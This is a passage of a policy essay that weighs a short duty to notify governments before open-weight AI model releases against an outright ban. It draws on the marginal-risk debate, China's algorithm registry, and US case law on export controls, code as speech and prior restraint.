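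A notification rule could limit this freedom without giving officials a veto by requiring the developer to name, before testing starts, the fields it will test, the attacker's assumed budget and the score that counts as failure. Such a requirement would also have answered METR's question about OpenAI's thresholds.

### What a pass or a fail justifies

The table shows what officials in country A could reasonably conclude from different results for Alder's model.

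| Result | What it justifies |
|---|---|
| The model helps with grid attacks as it stands | Asking Alder to wait, warning grid operators and retraining the model |
| It refuses, but a fine-tuned version helps | The same response, because others can fine-tune it too |
| The fine-tuned version helps, but no more than models already public | Warning grid operators now; delaying this release would achieve little |
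| A serious fine-tuning attack produces no useful help | Publishing the weights, with the date, methods and budget of the test on record |
| Testers had no time or access to fine-tune the model | Neither a pass nor a fail; officials should report what remains untested |

Kimi K3 belongs in the last row. Officials learned useful things about the hosted model but didn't establish what a determined group could do with its weights.

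A pass means that a team with a certain budget and certain methods failed to get dangerous help from the model by a certain date. That is a good reason to let a release go ahead, but not to stop watching the model afterwards. A pass that rests only on comparison with other open-weight models is even weaker evidence, because a series of small increases could eventually reach a dangerous level, as Wallace and colleagues warn.

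When a model fails a test, the result is stronger evidence of what the model can do than of how much harm it will cause. Simulated networks often have no defenders, and a model that answers biology questions well hasn't produced anything in a laboratory. Officials should also check how the testers got the result. If the testers needed millions of dollars and data that only the developer has, fewer attackers could repeat it than if they used public tools for an afternoon. Either result could justify a delay while defenders prepare, but a permanent refusal would need evidence that the danger will remain after defenders have prepared.

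## What do advocates of open release object, and what are the replies?

Most advocates of open release argue against banning models, and few discuss a duty to give notice. A ban would take useful models away from start-ups, researchers and countries that have no frontier developer, and it might not keep those models from criminals. A short notice period would leave the models available, so many of these objections hardly apply. But officials could start treating the notice as a request for permission, and developers in countries without the rule wouldn't have to wait.

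### The July letter and Amodei's reply

In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration considered acting against open models. Technology companies responded with an open letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is dated 24 July and has 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, Hugging Face and Mistral. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists more than 250 and adds Google, OpenAI and Amazon.

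The signatories argue that open weights let a hospital or a start-up build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices for every task. They also argue that customers can keep control of their data and avoid depending on a single supplier. They accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of the files and modified versions are hard to trace. But they don't think prohibition is the right response, and they ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions".

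The letter doesn't mention prior notice. It supports rigorous evaluation of models, so a company could have signed it and still accept a duty to file a notice before release. Some signatories would probably call that duty a premature restriction too.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, didn't sign the letter and published a reply on 27 July. He wrote that his company had never called for a ban on open weights. He called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about criminals. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has, a danger he considers the same whether or not the weights are public.

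Amodei wants tighter controls on chips and action against industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a competitor's. He also wants all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to undergo mandatory tests before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biology and alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended. He speaks well of industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He thinks testing would have to be global and include China to be effective.

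Amodei's proposal goes well beyond notice. He doesn't say who would run the tests, how long developers would have to wait or what would happen to a model that failed. If a failed model could not be released, the proposal would amount to prior approval.

Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and cheap open-weight models threaten that business. The company reached a valuation of $965 billion in May and is preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). A newsletter on Lawfare, an American law and national security site, cites an unnamed source close to the administration who said that leading AI labs or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months. Amodei denies that he wants protection from competitors.

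Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, points out that Nvidia benefits when many companies train and run models and no company is strong enough to develop its own chips. Hugging Face's business is running a platform for sharing models. The signatures of OpenAI and Google are harder to explain by self-interest, since both sell closed models that compete with free ones. These interests are a reason to look for evidence from people who don't profit either way, though they don't make anyone's argument wrong.

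### How much risk does a release add?

Many advocates of openness think that releasing a model adds little danger beyond what people can already do. Researchers call this added danger marginal risk. For example, if an open-weight model explains how to break into an old router, but a web search turns up the same instructions, publishing the model adds little marginal risk.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a six-step framework for assessing the marginal risk of open models. The table applies each step to GLM-5.3.

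| Step | What the analyst asks | Exploits written with GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Who would misuse the model, and how? | Criminals use it to break into computers through flaws in common software |
| Existing risk | What could they do without open models? | Use skilled hackers, older tools or resold access to closed models |
| Existing defences | What already stops them? | Updates, network security and monitoring by companies that host models |
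| Evidence of marginal risk | What does the open model add? | Cheap, private exploit-writing, which Epoch AI demonstrated on Firefox; nobody has counted the crimes |
| Ease of defending | How well could people respond to the added danger? | Browsers can update weekly; hospitals and small firms are slower |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What could make the answer wrong? | Test networks had no defenders; criminals may lack the money, hardware or skill |

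It is easy to skip the framework's comparison with existing tools and show that a model answers dangerous questions without checking whether a search engine answers them too. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found that research on several dangers, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, was too incomplete to establish the marginal risk. They thought this risk was low for automated searches for software flaws, but found it was considerable for fake sexual images of real people, so the framework doesn't always favour openness.

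Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox using GLM-5.3 showed that this verdict is out of date for cyberattacks. Fasano and colleagues conclude that the model's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious hackers can do. They also report that the simple techniques that defeated those safeguards failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Because that comparison favors Anthropic, their employer, outside researchers should try to replicate it.

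It is much less clear how much extra crime this causes, because attackers can also use closed models through resellers. The evidence on biology has changed less, because when OpenAI tested its own gpt-oss by attacking it, it found only a small gain in biological capability over other open-weight models.

Nathan Lambert, who signed the July letter through his newsletter, Interconnects, made a bold version of the low-risk argument in early October 2026. He wrote that if Anthropic's Claude Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought cyber incidents would have increased, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in risk. He cited GLM-5.3 as evidence, because its weights had been public for over a month and he saw little sign that much had changed.

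A wave of serious software flaws followed, which some people called "Black October". One was in PHP, the programming language behind much of the web. On 30 October, Lambert largely stood by his claim but wrote that he was nervous and not a cyber expert. He now expects that software companies will have to change how they work at considerable expense, and he conceded that "fine" may have been the wrong word for this. He still objected to predictions of an "actual disaster", and noted that the chaos had so far affected only organisations running large digital products.

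Black October is weak evidence about open weights in particular. Researchers found the PHP flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026). A large number of reported flaws can also mean that defenders are finding them first. Lambert wrote nearly a month before Britain's cyber agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, though the agency didn't separate open models from closed ones. His prediction that public infrastructure will hold up hasn't failed so far, but it has been tested for only two months.

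His earlier confidence also depended on open models lagging behind closed ones. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he called it a blessing that open models reproduce a closed lab's abilities 6 to 18 months later. For cyberattacks, Barry and Britain's AI Security Institute found lags of four to seven months, near or below the bottom of that range. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, which is neutral about open models, expects closed models to keep a lead of about six months and considers that enough time to warn people and prepare.

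The marginal-risk argument is much stronger against a ban than against notice. Officials who want to prohibit a model should have to show that it adds danger. But somebody has to test the model to find out, and the results are most useful before the model is uploaded. Notice would give testers a chance to do this in time. It would also make developers file forms for models that turn out to add no danger, so the threshold for requiring notice matters.

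### Countries that depend on other people's models

A country without a frontier developer can rent access to a closed model, build on an open one or train its own. The US order against Anthropic in June 2026 showed the danger of renting, though officials later reversed it. The order unnerved executives, who warned that it might undercut Washington's efforts to sell American AI abroad, according to a Politico report quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Policy researcher Saif Khan expected the order to lead much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models, at least at the margin, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026).

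Nobody can switch off weights that a country has already downloaded. This permanence alarms safety officials, but it also protects the country if a foreign government or company later decides to withdraw access.

Many governments rely on open-weight models. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty of them are building large language models, and 40 of those disclose their method. Nineteen start from an existing open-weight model, 17 train from scratch and 4 do both. So 23 of the 40, or 58%, build at least partly on weights that others published. The figures don't show how many need a frontier model. A project that adapts a model to a local language might do well with an older or smaller one, which a notice rule for frontier models wouldn't cover.

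The best reply is that free weights can create a new dependency. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's approach with Huawei's in telecoms. The developer gives the model away, sells products and services around it, and profits from customers who can no longer easily leave. CFG, a European think tank, similarly warns that uncritical use of Chinese open-weight models would replace Europe's dependence on American companies with dependence on Chinese ones. Both have a point about later versions and support, for which users may still depend on the developer. But a ministry with a copy of the weights can keep using it or move it to another supplier's machines, which a customer of a closed service can't do.

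Beijing may also restrict future releases. On 8 July, Reuters reported that the Chinese commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. In October, the CNAS article *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* described China's draft export controls as a potential shift in the country's long support for open models. The commerce ministry has since promised automatic licences for open releases, so they can continue for now.

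A ban in Alder's home country, A, could permanently deprive country B of the model. A 30-day notice would make B wait up to a month, which matters little to a national AI project that takes a year. However, A's government would also learn from the notice exactly when it has its last chance to stop the release. If A sent the same notice to B, B could at least object or look for another model before A blocked the release.

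### Does openness help defenders?

The signatories of the July letter argue that openness can make AI safer. They say defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that researchers outside the big labs can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop protections. Closed models, they add, can fail in ways outsiders never see, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, wrote in The Batch that an accidental attack on Hugging Face had shown how open models make cyber defence easier. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open-weight systems aren't inherently less secure than closed ones.

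The letter draws on the history of open-source software, where many people can read the code and repair it. Weights differ from code because nobody can read billions of numbers line by line to find a fault, and because users can easily remove a model's safeguards.

Amodei disputes that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, using biology as his example. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Defending against it could take years even in the best case, as the American programme to develop and distribute COVID-19 vaccines showed. He thinks testing should settle such questions. Tests can show what help a model gives an attacker, but they are less useful for predicting how quickly a country could make and distribute a vaccine.

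In cybersecurity, the evidence supports both sides. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can help people secure their systems, and Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox led Mozilla to fix a flaw. But criminals also benefit from running models privately. Saxe warns in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that they could find unknown flaws "in the shadows" and run long romance and investment scams with little human supervision. No company can watch for these uses when the model runs on the criminal's own machine. Saxe still wants the debate to move beyond denying attackers access to frontier models.

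The research benefit is easier to establish. Officials who had GLM-5.2's weights could test it more freely than they could test Kimi K3 before its release. Most work on filtering training data and resisting tampering also requires access to a model's weights. A developer can give testers that access privately, but it then chooses who they are. If the weights are public, a university can check the developer's claims without an invitation.

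A ban would end that independent work on the banned model, while a short notice period would only postpone it by a few weeks. Epoch published its Firefox results about two months after the GLM-5.3 weights came out, so a further 30-day wait would have delayed both a useful finding and any criminal use of the model.

### If rivals publish anyway

Suppose the United States forbids Alder to publish its weights, and a Chinese company publishes an equally capable model two months later. American researchers and businesses would have lost a domestic model, and attackers would have the capability anyway. *Model Panic*, from the free-market Washington think tank R Street, asks policymakers whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only decides who gets it easily and who has to look elsewhere.

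Uren (2026) gives a practical version of the argument. In June, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren takes this to mean that the agencies no longer believe anyone can limit powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users, and he agrees.

A ban can also harm the country that imposes it. Brookings argues that American rules penalising open weights would favour closed systems at home and leave global leadership in open models to other countries. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, reports that most Chinese labs publish their weights and that the resulting widespread use helps the labs improve their models.

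The argument that an American restriction would be futile assumes that somebody else will always publish the next model, which may not stay true. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, predicts that China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable. Webster is less certain, because he thinks the Chinese government hasn't settled how to balance openness and security. Few developers publish models near the frontier, and most of them answer to Beijing. If Beijing stopped those releases, the futility argument would be weaker.

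Even when a rival does publish an open-weight model, two more months without one can help defenders who need that time. That benefit wouldn't justify a permanent ban, whose advocates have to explain what happens once the rival releases its model.

The futility argument gives some support to notice, because notice can work without keeping the model from anyone. If attackers will get the capability whatever governments do, as Uren believes, a release date and a description of the danger become more useful to defenders.

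The competitive harm from a standstill is a more serious objection. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3's successor 100 days after K3's were due. If the law had delayed K3 by 30 days without delaying other companies' releases, K3 would have lost almost a third of its time before the successor came out. A rival with a similar model could have used the month to win over developers, who might not have switched back.

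A developer can reduce the harm from a delay by filing early or selling hosted access first. Z.ai voluntarily delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks in a very competitive market, which is some evidence that companies can tolerate a short wait, although thirty days would be about twice as long.

Amodei responds to concerns about foreign competition by proposing to include everyone. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons because they threaten China too. Until China agrees, an American rule would bind Amazon and Nvidia but not Moonshot or Z.ai, unless the rule also covered foreign models sold in the American market.

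### The cost to small developers

Harry Godfrey, who runs the Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 Silicon Valley start-ups, warned that a ban "would be an existential threat to hundreds of companies", according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). These companies use open models from China and elsewhere in their products, and a ban could force them to rebuild those products or pay for a closed model. A notification requirement wouldn't, because it applies to the developer that publishes the model, and start-ups can still download it.

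A notification duty could affect small companies that publish their own models, but a sensible threshold would exclude nearly all of them, since few start-ups can afford a frontier training run. Those that can, such as Thinking Machines, have far more money than a typical small developer. Limiting the duty to the most capable models would also match the exemption that Amodei supports.

However, the threshold has to keep covering only the developers legislators intended. Training becomes cheaper as methods improve, so a fixed compute threshold gradually covers smaller companies. A capability threshold could cover them suddenly, if a start-up fine-tuned someone else's model to be very good at hacking. Officials may especially want notice from that start-up, but it may also be the developer least prepared to file.

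A developer's costs depend on which step the law requires. Filling in a form with a name, a date and a description of the model takes a day or so, but a worst-case test costs far more. If a serious assessment costs $1 million, it adds 20% to the expenses of a company that spent $5 million on training, but only 0.2% for one that spent $500 million. A government that wants assessments from small developers could spare them this expense by paying for the tests or running them itself.

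### When a filing becomes a permit

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", according to Fortune (2026). The DMV is the American office that issues driving licences, and drivers complain about its queues. Fortune replied in its headline that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That addresses the claim that licensing would cripple AI companies, but someone who supports prior notification might still oppose licensing and worry that notification would lead to it.

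China's algorithm registry is a good test of that worry. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous article on the China newsletter ChinaTalk, traces it through official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers from April to June 2024. The requirements grew in three stages:

- In March 2022, a rule on recommendation algorithms required companies to file details within ten working days of offering a service. Officials usually heard about a service after it had started, so the filing couldn't hold up a launch.
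- In 2023, the rule on generative AI required similar filings and security assessments. Its text didn't mention a new procedure.
- By 2024, regulators had added a second and much harder registration for generative AI offered to the public. Companies gave officials test accounts before launch. If the officials disliked how the model behaved, the company retrained it and they tested it again.

Experts disagreed about whether this was registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many firms only had to register their security assessments and didn't need a licence. Matt Sheehan concluded that regulators treated registration more like licensing, withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's account for public chatbots. Zhang's description fits the original algorithm filing, which remained largely a formality.

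By August 2024, 190 models had completed the harder procedure. Nobody outside the government knows how many gave up, because officials publish only successful filings. One lawyer pointed out that a company can't formally fail, since it can adjust the model and try again, sometimes for a long time. In May 2024 a Chinese news site estimated that about 45% of China's 305 models had registered, but 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have wanted to offer them to the public.

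The precedent has limits. The interviews are more than two years old, and the procedure was already changing then. The people Bit Wise interviewed said officials cared most about the content of a model's answers. A government that censors chatbots has an unusually strong reason to delay a launch. The registry also covers services, and officials can keep asking for changes to a service after it launches.

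It still shows how the change can happen without a new law. A company needed officials to accept its filing, and no clear procedure limited what they could demand before accepting it. "Practice started first," one lawyer told Bit Wise. Officials also struggled to keep up with the number of filings and were considering restricting the harder procedure to high-risk models. When an office has to accept each notice, a backlog can delay a release even if no official intends it.

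DeepSeek and MiniMax completed China's October 2026 registration for technology exports within about a week, and there is no public sign that officials tested their models first. But the rule is less than two months old, and China's algorithm registry took about two years to become stricter.

Notification can turn into a requirement for approval in democracies too. OpenAI postponed model releases in summer 2026 while American officials finished a review that was supposed to be voluntary. A company that needs government contracts, export licences or goodwill may treat a request to wait as an order.

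Careful drafting can make it harder to turn a notice requirement into an approval requirement. The law can treat a notice as complete when the developer sends it, list everything the form may ask for, and allow the release after a fixed number of days even if nobody replies. Officials who want to stop a release would then have to use a separate power and defend their decision in court. A later legislature could still change the law, but it would have to do so openly.

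### Which objections does a short notice duty escape?

The rule considered in the table applies only to frontier models. Developers file a short form, wait up to 30 days and may then publish unless a court or another law forbids it.

| Objection | Against a ban | Against the short notice duty |
|---|---|---|
| The release adds little risk | Strong when nobody has shown a danger | Mostly escapes it; harmless models cost a form and a wait |
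| A few companies and countries gain too much power | Strong | Mostly escapes it, because the weights still come out |
| Openness helps defence and research | Strong for cybersecurity, weaker for biology | Escapes it, apart from a delay of a few weeks |
| Attackers will get a rival's model | Strong while rivals keep publishing | Escapes it; defenders still benefit from a warning |
| Foreign rivals gain an advantage | Strong | Doesn't escape it if foreign developers needn't wait |
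| Small companies can't afford it | Strong for those that use the banned models | Escapes it if the threshold is high and no costly test is required |
| Notice will become approval | Doesn't apply, since a ban is already stricter | Doesn't escape it; drafting can only reduce the danger |

Some objections apply however short the notice period is. In the United States, a developer might argue that having to warn the government before publishing restricts free speech. An anonymous publisher could ignore the duty, so the burden would fall on companies that were willing to cooperate anyway. And if defenders have already had several months to prepare because of an earlier closed model, an extra 30 days may not be worth even a small burden.

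An advocate of openness could therefore reject Amodei's mandatory tests and still accept a duty to file a form and wait a fixed period before release. Lawmakers would make that duty easier to accept by having it expire after a few years. To renew it, they would have to show that officials had used the notices to warn someone and had not used them to delay releases.

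## Can a government lawfully require notice before code or weights are published?

In the United States, a duty to give brief notice would probably survive a court challenge, but a duty to get permission first would be much more likely to fail. From 2000, people who published encryption source code had to email officials its web address, which is a precedent for requiring notice. No court seems to have decided whether weights count as speech, which affects how strictly judges would examine either rule. European law allows more controls before publication.

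### From export licences to an email

Encryption software scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. For decades the US government treated strong encryption as a military technology that nobody could export without a licence. In 1996 President Clinton moved most of it from the military export list to the Commerce Department's list but kept the licence requirement. Posting an encryption program online generally counted as exporting it, because foreigners could download it, so programmers needed permission to publish.

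The government said it was controlling what the software did, regardless of any ideas the code might also express. That explanation is still in *§ 742.15 Encryption items*, a regulation of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him two to one. It held that his source code, the human-readable text of the program, was expression, because cryptographers use such code to set out and test their ideas. It also held that the government's licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it happens, because officials had almost unlimited discretion, some applications could wait indefinitely, and an applicant who lost couldn't ask a court to review the decision.

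The Ninth Circuit withdrew that opinion later in 1999 so that more judges could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place. The opinion isn't binding, although judges still discuss it.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. Officials told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code without a licence but would need one for an electronic version. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the licensing rules were lawful.

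By then the government had changed the rules. In January 2000 the export bureau, then called BXA, let people publish encryption source code without a licence if they told the bureau where it was, or sent a copy, "by the time of export". They could give notice by email and had to do so only for the first export. People who later used the code didn't have to notify anyone. Instructions from BIS, as the bureau is now called, also told publishers to copy the message to an "Encryption Request Coordinator" at a National Security Agency address.

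Officials later eased the duty. An October 2000 rule extended the email route to object code, the machine-readable version of a program, if it was free of charge (Federal Register, 2000). A 2004 rule ended the duty to report updates to code that stayed at the same web address (Federal Register, 2004).

Since March 2021, only publishers of source code for "non-standard cryptography" have had to "notify BIS and the ENC Encryption Request Coordinator via email of the internet location" of their code. The term roughly means encryption methods that no recognised standards body has adopted and nobody has otherwise published. Other encryption source code falls outside the export rules once it is published, with no notice required.

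The government doesn't appear to have published how many emails it received or what officials did with them. At least some large publishers complied, including the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts hundreds of open-source projects. It gave its volunteers filing instructions and kept a public list of the software concerned. This shows that the duty was workable for organisations with few paid staff, but gives little indication of how many lone programmers complied or whether the notices made anyone safer.

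The encryption rule helps answer the fear that a notice requirement will turn into a permission requirement. China's algorithm registry became stricter over two years, but the American email requirement replaced a licence and then narrowed over two decades. The email was much less than a warning, though, because a programmer could send it at the moment of publication, which left officials no time to act, and it didn't have to describe any danger. Courts never settled whether even this requirement was constitutional. Bernstein continued his case after the change, but a judge dismissed it in 2003 after the government said it wouldn't enforce the remaining rules against him.

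### Why American export controls don't reach published weights

American export rules don't apply to most information and software that anyone can get and freely pass on. Posting a file on a public website is one way to meet that test. If Alder uploads its weights under a permissive licence, people abroad can download them without Alder applying for an export licence. By contrast, China's registration duty applies to a model's first upload.

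In January 2025, the Biden administration briefly planned a rule to control the weights of some advanced models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that the rule covered closed weights but excluded published ones. In May, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. In a July 2025 paper, the National Security Policy Center found that open-weight models fell outside any licensing regime and urged policymakers to look for ways to regulate weight transfers.

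The exclusion for published material comes from the Commerce Department's own regulations, and the department has made exceptions for encryption code and for files that a 3D printer can use directly to make a gun. The gun files stay under export control even when they are on a public website. The department could perhaps treat frontier weights like encryption code, leaving them outside the controls if the developer sends a notice, but it would then have to defend the exception in court.

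In June 2026, the US government used its export powers against two hosted models. The order required a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to Uren, this was the first time the government had applied export controls to a model instead of the chips used to train it.

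Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish it. An order to Alder would therefore have to come before the upload, though officials might still pressure chip suppliers or hosts afterwards.

A more sceptical article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would be porous and disrupt American innovation. It recommends choosing how to release each model according to its risks. That fits a notice rule fairly well, since officials need to know about a model before they can judge the risks of releasing it.

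### Are weights speech?

Judges reviewing a law that restricts code first ask whether the First Amendment covers the code. If it does, they ask whether the government has a good enough reason for the restriction. A law can therefore restrict speech and still be valid.

Courts use two main standards to answer the second question. Strict scrutiny usually applies to laws that target what someone says, and it requires the restriction to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Intermediate scrutiny, for laws that don't depend on the message, is easier to satisfy and requires an important interest.

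In 2001, the Second Circuit applied intermediate scrutiny to a ban on distributing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court accepted that both source code and object code can be speech when programmers use them to communicate with each other. But it upheld the ban because the ban targeted what the program made a computer do.

The newest appeals ruling concerns files for 3D-printed guns. New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to residents who aren't licensed gun manufacturers, and the company Defense Distributed sued. In February, Judge Krause (2026) wrote for a unanimous Third Circuit panel in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* that the First Amendment doesn't cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use. She compared sharing such code to robbing a bank, which may be an instructive way to teach robbery but isn't protected speech.

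Krause listed what a court must examine before it decides whether particular code is covered. The table applies her list to Alder's weights.

| What the court examines | Alder's weights |
|---|---|
| The technical nature of the code | Billions of numbers that nobody can read as text, closer to object code than source code |
| How people use it | Most load it into software and run it; some researchers study the numbers |
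| Who communicates with whom | Mainly the developer with a machine; arguably also the developer with other researchers |
| Its purpose | To answer questions and carry out tasks, perhaps also to share scientific work |
| What it communicates | Very little until someone runs it, though its answers then read like speech |

The court didn't decide whether gun files are speech. Defense Distributed lost because its complaint didn't explain what the files were and how people used them, and the company had turned down a chance to add those facts. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), a law journal article, calls the ruling a new obstacle. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) gives a more optimistic reading for technology companies, because the court confirmed that code can be protected. Both are right, since courts will consider a developer's claim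 that its code is protected but will require evidence.

The ruling may not last. In April, the Third Circuit refused to rehear the case (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*), but in August, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers code that communicates something "without more". Edwards (2026) reported in September that the Court had told New Jersey to respond (*SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*). The Court accepts few of the cases it is offered, and this one also involves a dispute about which court should have heard it.

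Several lawyers argue that weights would fail the Third Circuit's test or one like it. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, points out that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights mainly instruct a machine. Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, adds that engineers don't discuss a model parameter by parameter. He thinks the First Amendment probably does protect the training algorithms, which engineers write and read as text. On this view, Alder could have a right to publish its training code but not the resulting model.

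The strongest arguments on the other side start from a model's output. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that developers exercise editorial control when they choose training data and decide how a model should behave. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about how social media companies select and arrange posts. The Abundance Institute likewise told the NTIA in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict publishing and using open models.

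These arguments would be strong against a law that told Alder to remove political opinions from its model, but they help less against a rule about when Alder may upload the file. Salib, a law professor, argues that AI outputs aren't anyone's protected speech, but that the First Amendment still applies, less strictly, when a government regulates tools that help people speak or listen. Paper and ink aren't speech either, but the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' use of them in 1983.

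Researchers who study weights to learn how models work could also give evidence that weights carry information from one expert to another. That evidence would put someone publishing weights for research in a position closer to that of the programmers in the Second Circuit's case. A company that mainly wants customers to run its model would find that argument harder to make.

A notice requirement might be lawful even if weights are speech. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that weights are much less expressive than source code, and that courts have repeatedly upheld restrictions on source code. It predicts that courts will apply intermediate scrutiny to safety rules and uphold them. *The Once and Future Fable 5*, a commentary on the June order, accepts that code is speech but notes that governments regulate a lot of speech.

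### When the law requires permission

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he couldn't say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. A prediction that someone might misuse Alder's model would rarely meet that standard.

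Judges have occasionally let the government block publication. In 1979, a federal judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, and no higher court ruled on it. An order against published weights would probably end the same way, with the weights available elsewhere.

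A licensing system is a milder kind of prior restraint, because it sets up a procedure instead of banning one publication. The leading case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), about a state board that had to approve every film before a cinema showed it. Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film without submitting it. The board agreed it would have approved the film, but the state convicted him anyway. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction and set out what a censorship system must provide:

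- The censor must go to court to stop a film and must prove that the law allows it.
- Any ban before the court rules can last only for a short, fixed period.
- The court must decide promptly.

These safeguards aren't always necessary. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court upheld a permit requirement for events of more than fifty people in public parks. The permit rules didn't depend on what anyone planned to say, and officials had 28 days to answer. Mark thinks some AI safety rules could qualify for this lighter treatment, but doubts that all would. A test for biological danger has to examine the text a model writes, so a rule requiring that test could depend on content.

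A threshold based on computing power is easier to defend in court because it doesn't depend on a model's answers, but it can miss a small model trained to be very good at hacking. A threshold based on dangerous answers would catch that model, but courts would probably review it more strictly.

Mark believes a licensing law might survive even strict scrutiny. He relies on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government ban legal training for designated terrorist groups without proof that the groups were planning an imminent attack. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because those trainers would have worked directly with known groups, whereas Alder would publish its model to everyone. The institute that hosts Mark's paper calls it a starting point and says the subject is outside its team's expertise.

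Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are speech, but wants any licensing regime to include First Amendment protections regardless. This is sensible, because without them the whole regime might fail if a court later ruled that weights are speech.

Under such protections, modeled on *Freedman*, Alder might apply on day 0, and officials would have until day 30 to approve the release or ask a court to stop it. If they did neither, Alder could upload the weights. If they sued, they would have to prove the danger, and a judge would have perhaps another 30 days to rule. The government would have a good argument for keeping the files offline during those 30 days, since a later judgment couldn't bring them back. The law should also specify when an approval becomes a right that officials can't withdraw without a hearing, which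 Mark considers a requirement of due process.

### When the law requires only notice

A notice requirement avoids the main problem with licensing because an official who dislikes a model can't use the notice to stop its release. Alder writes to the authority and then publishes. A court would therefore focus less on censorship and more on what the law makes Alder tell the government.

Requiring notice can raise a First Amendment problem, because the right to speak includes some right not to speak. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, warn that state laws requiring AI companies to disclose information may violate the amendment, and describe California as an early test case. Courts are usually more lenient when a business has to state plain facts about its product, so requiring a model's name, size and release date should be fairly safe. A requirement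 to describe the model's social dangers is easier to challenge, since the developer may disagree that they exist.

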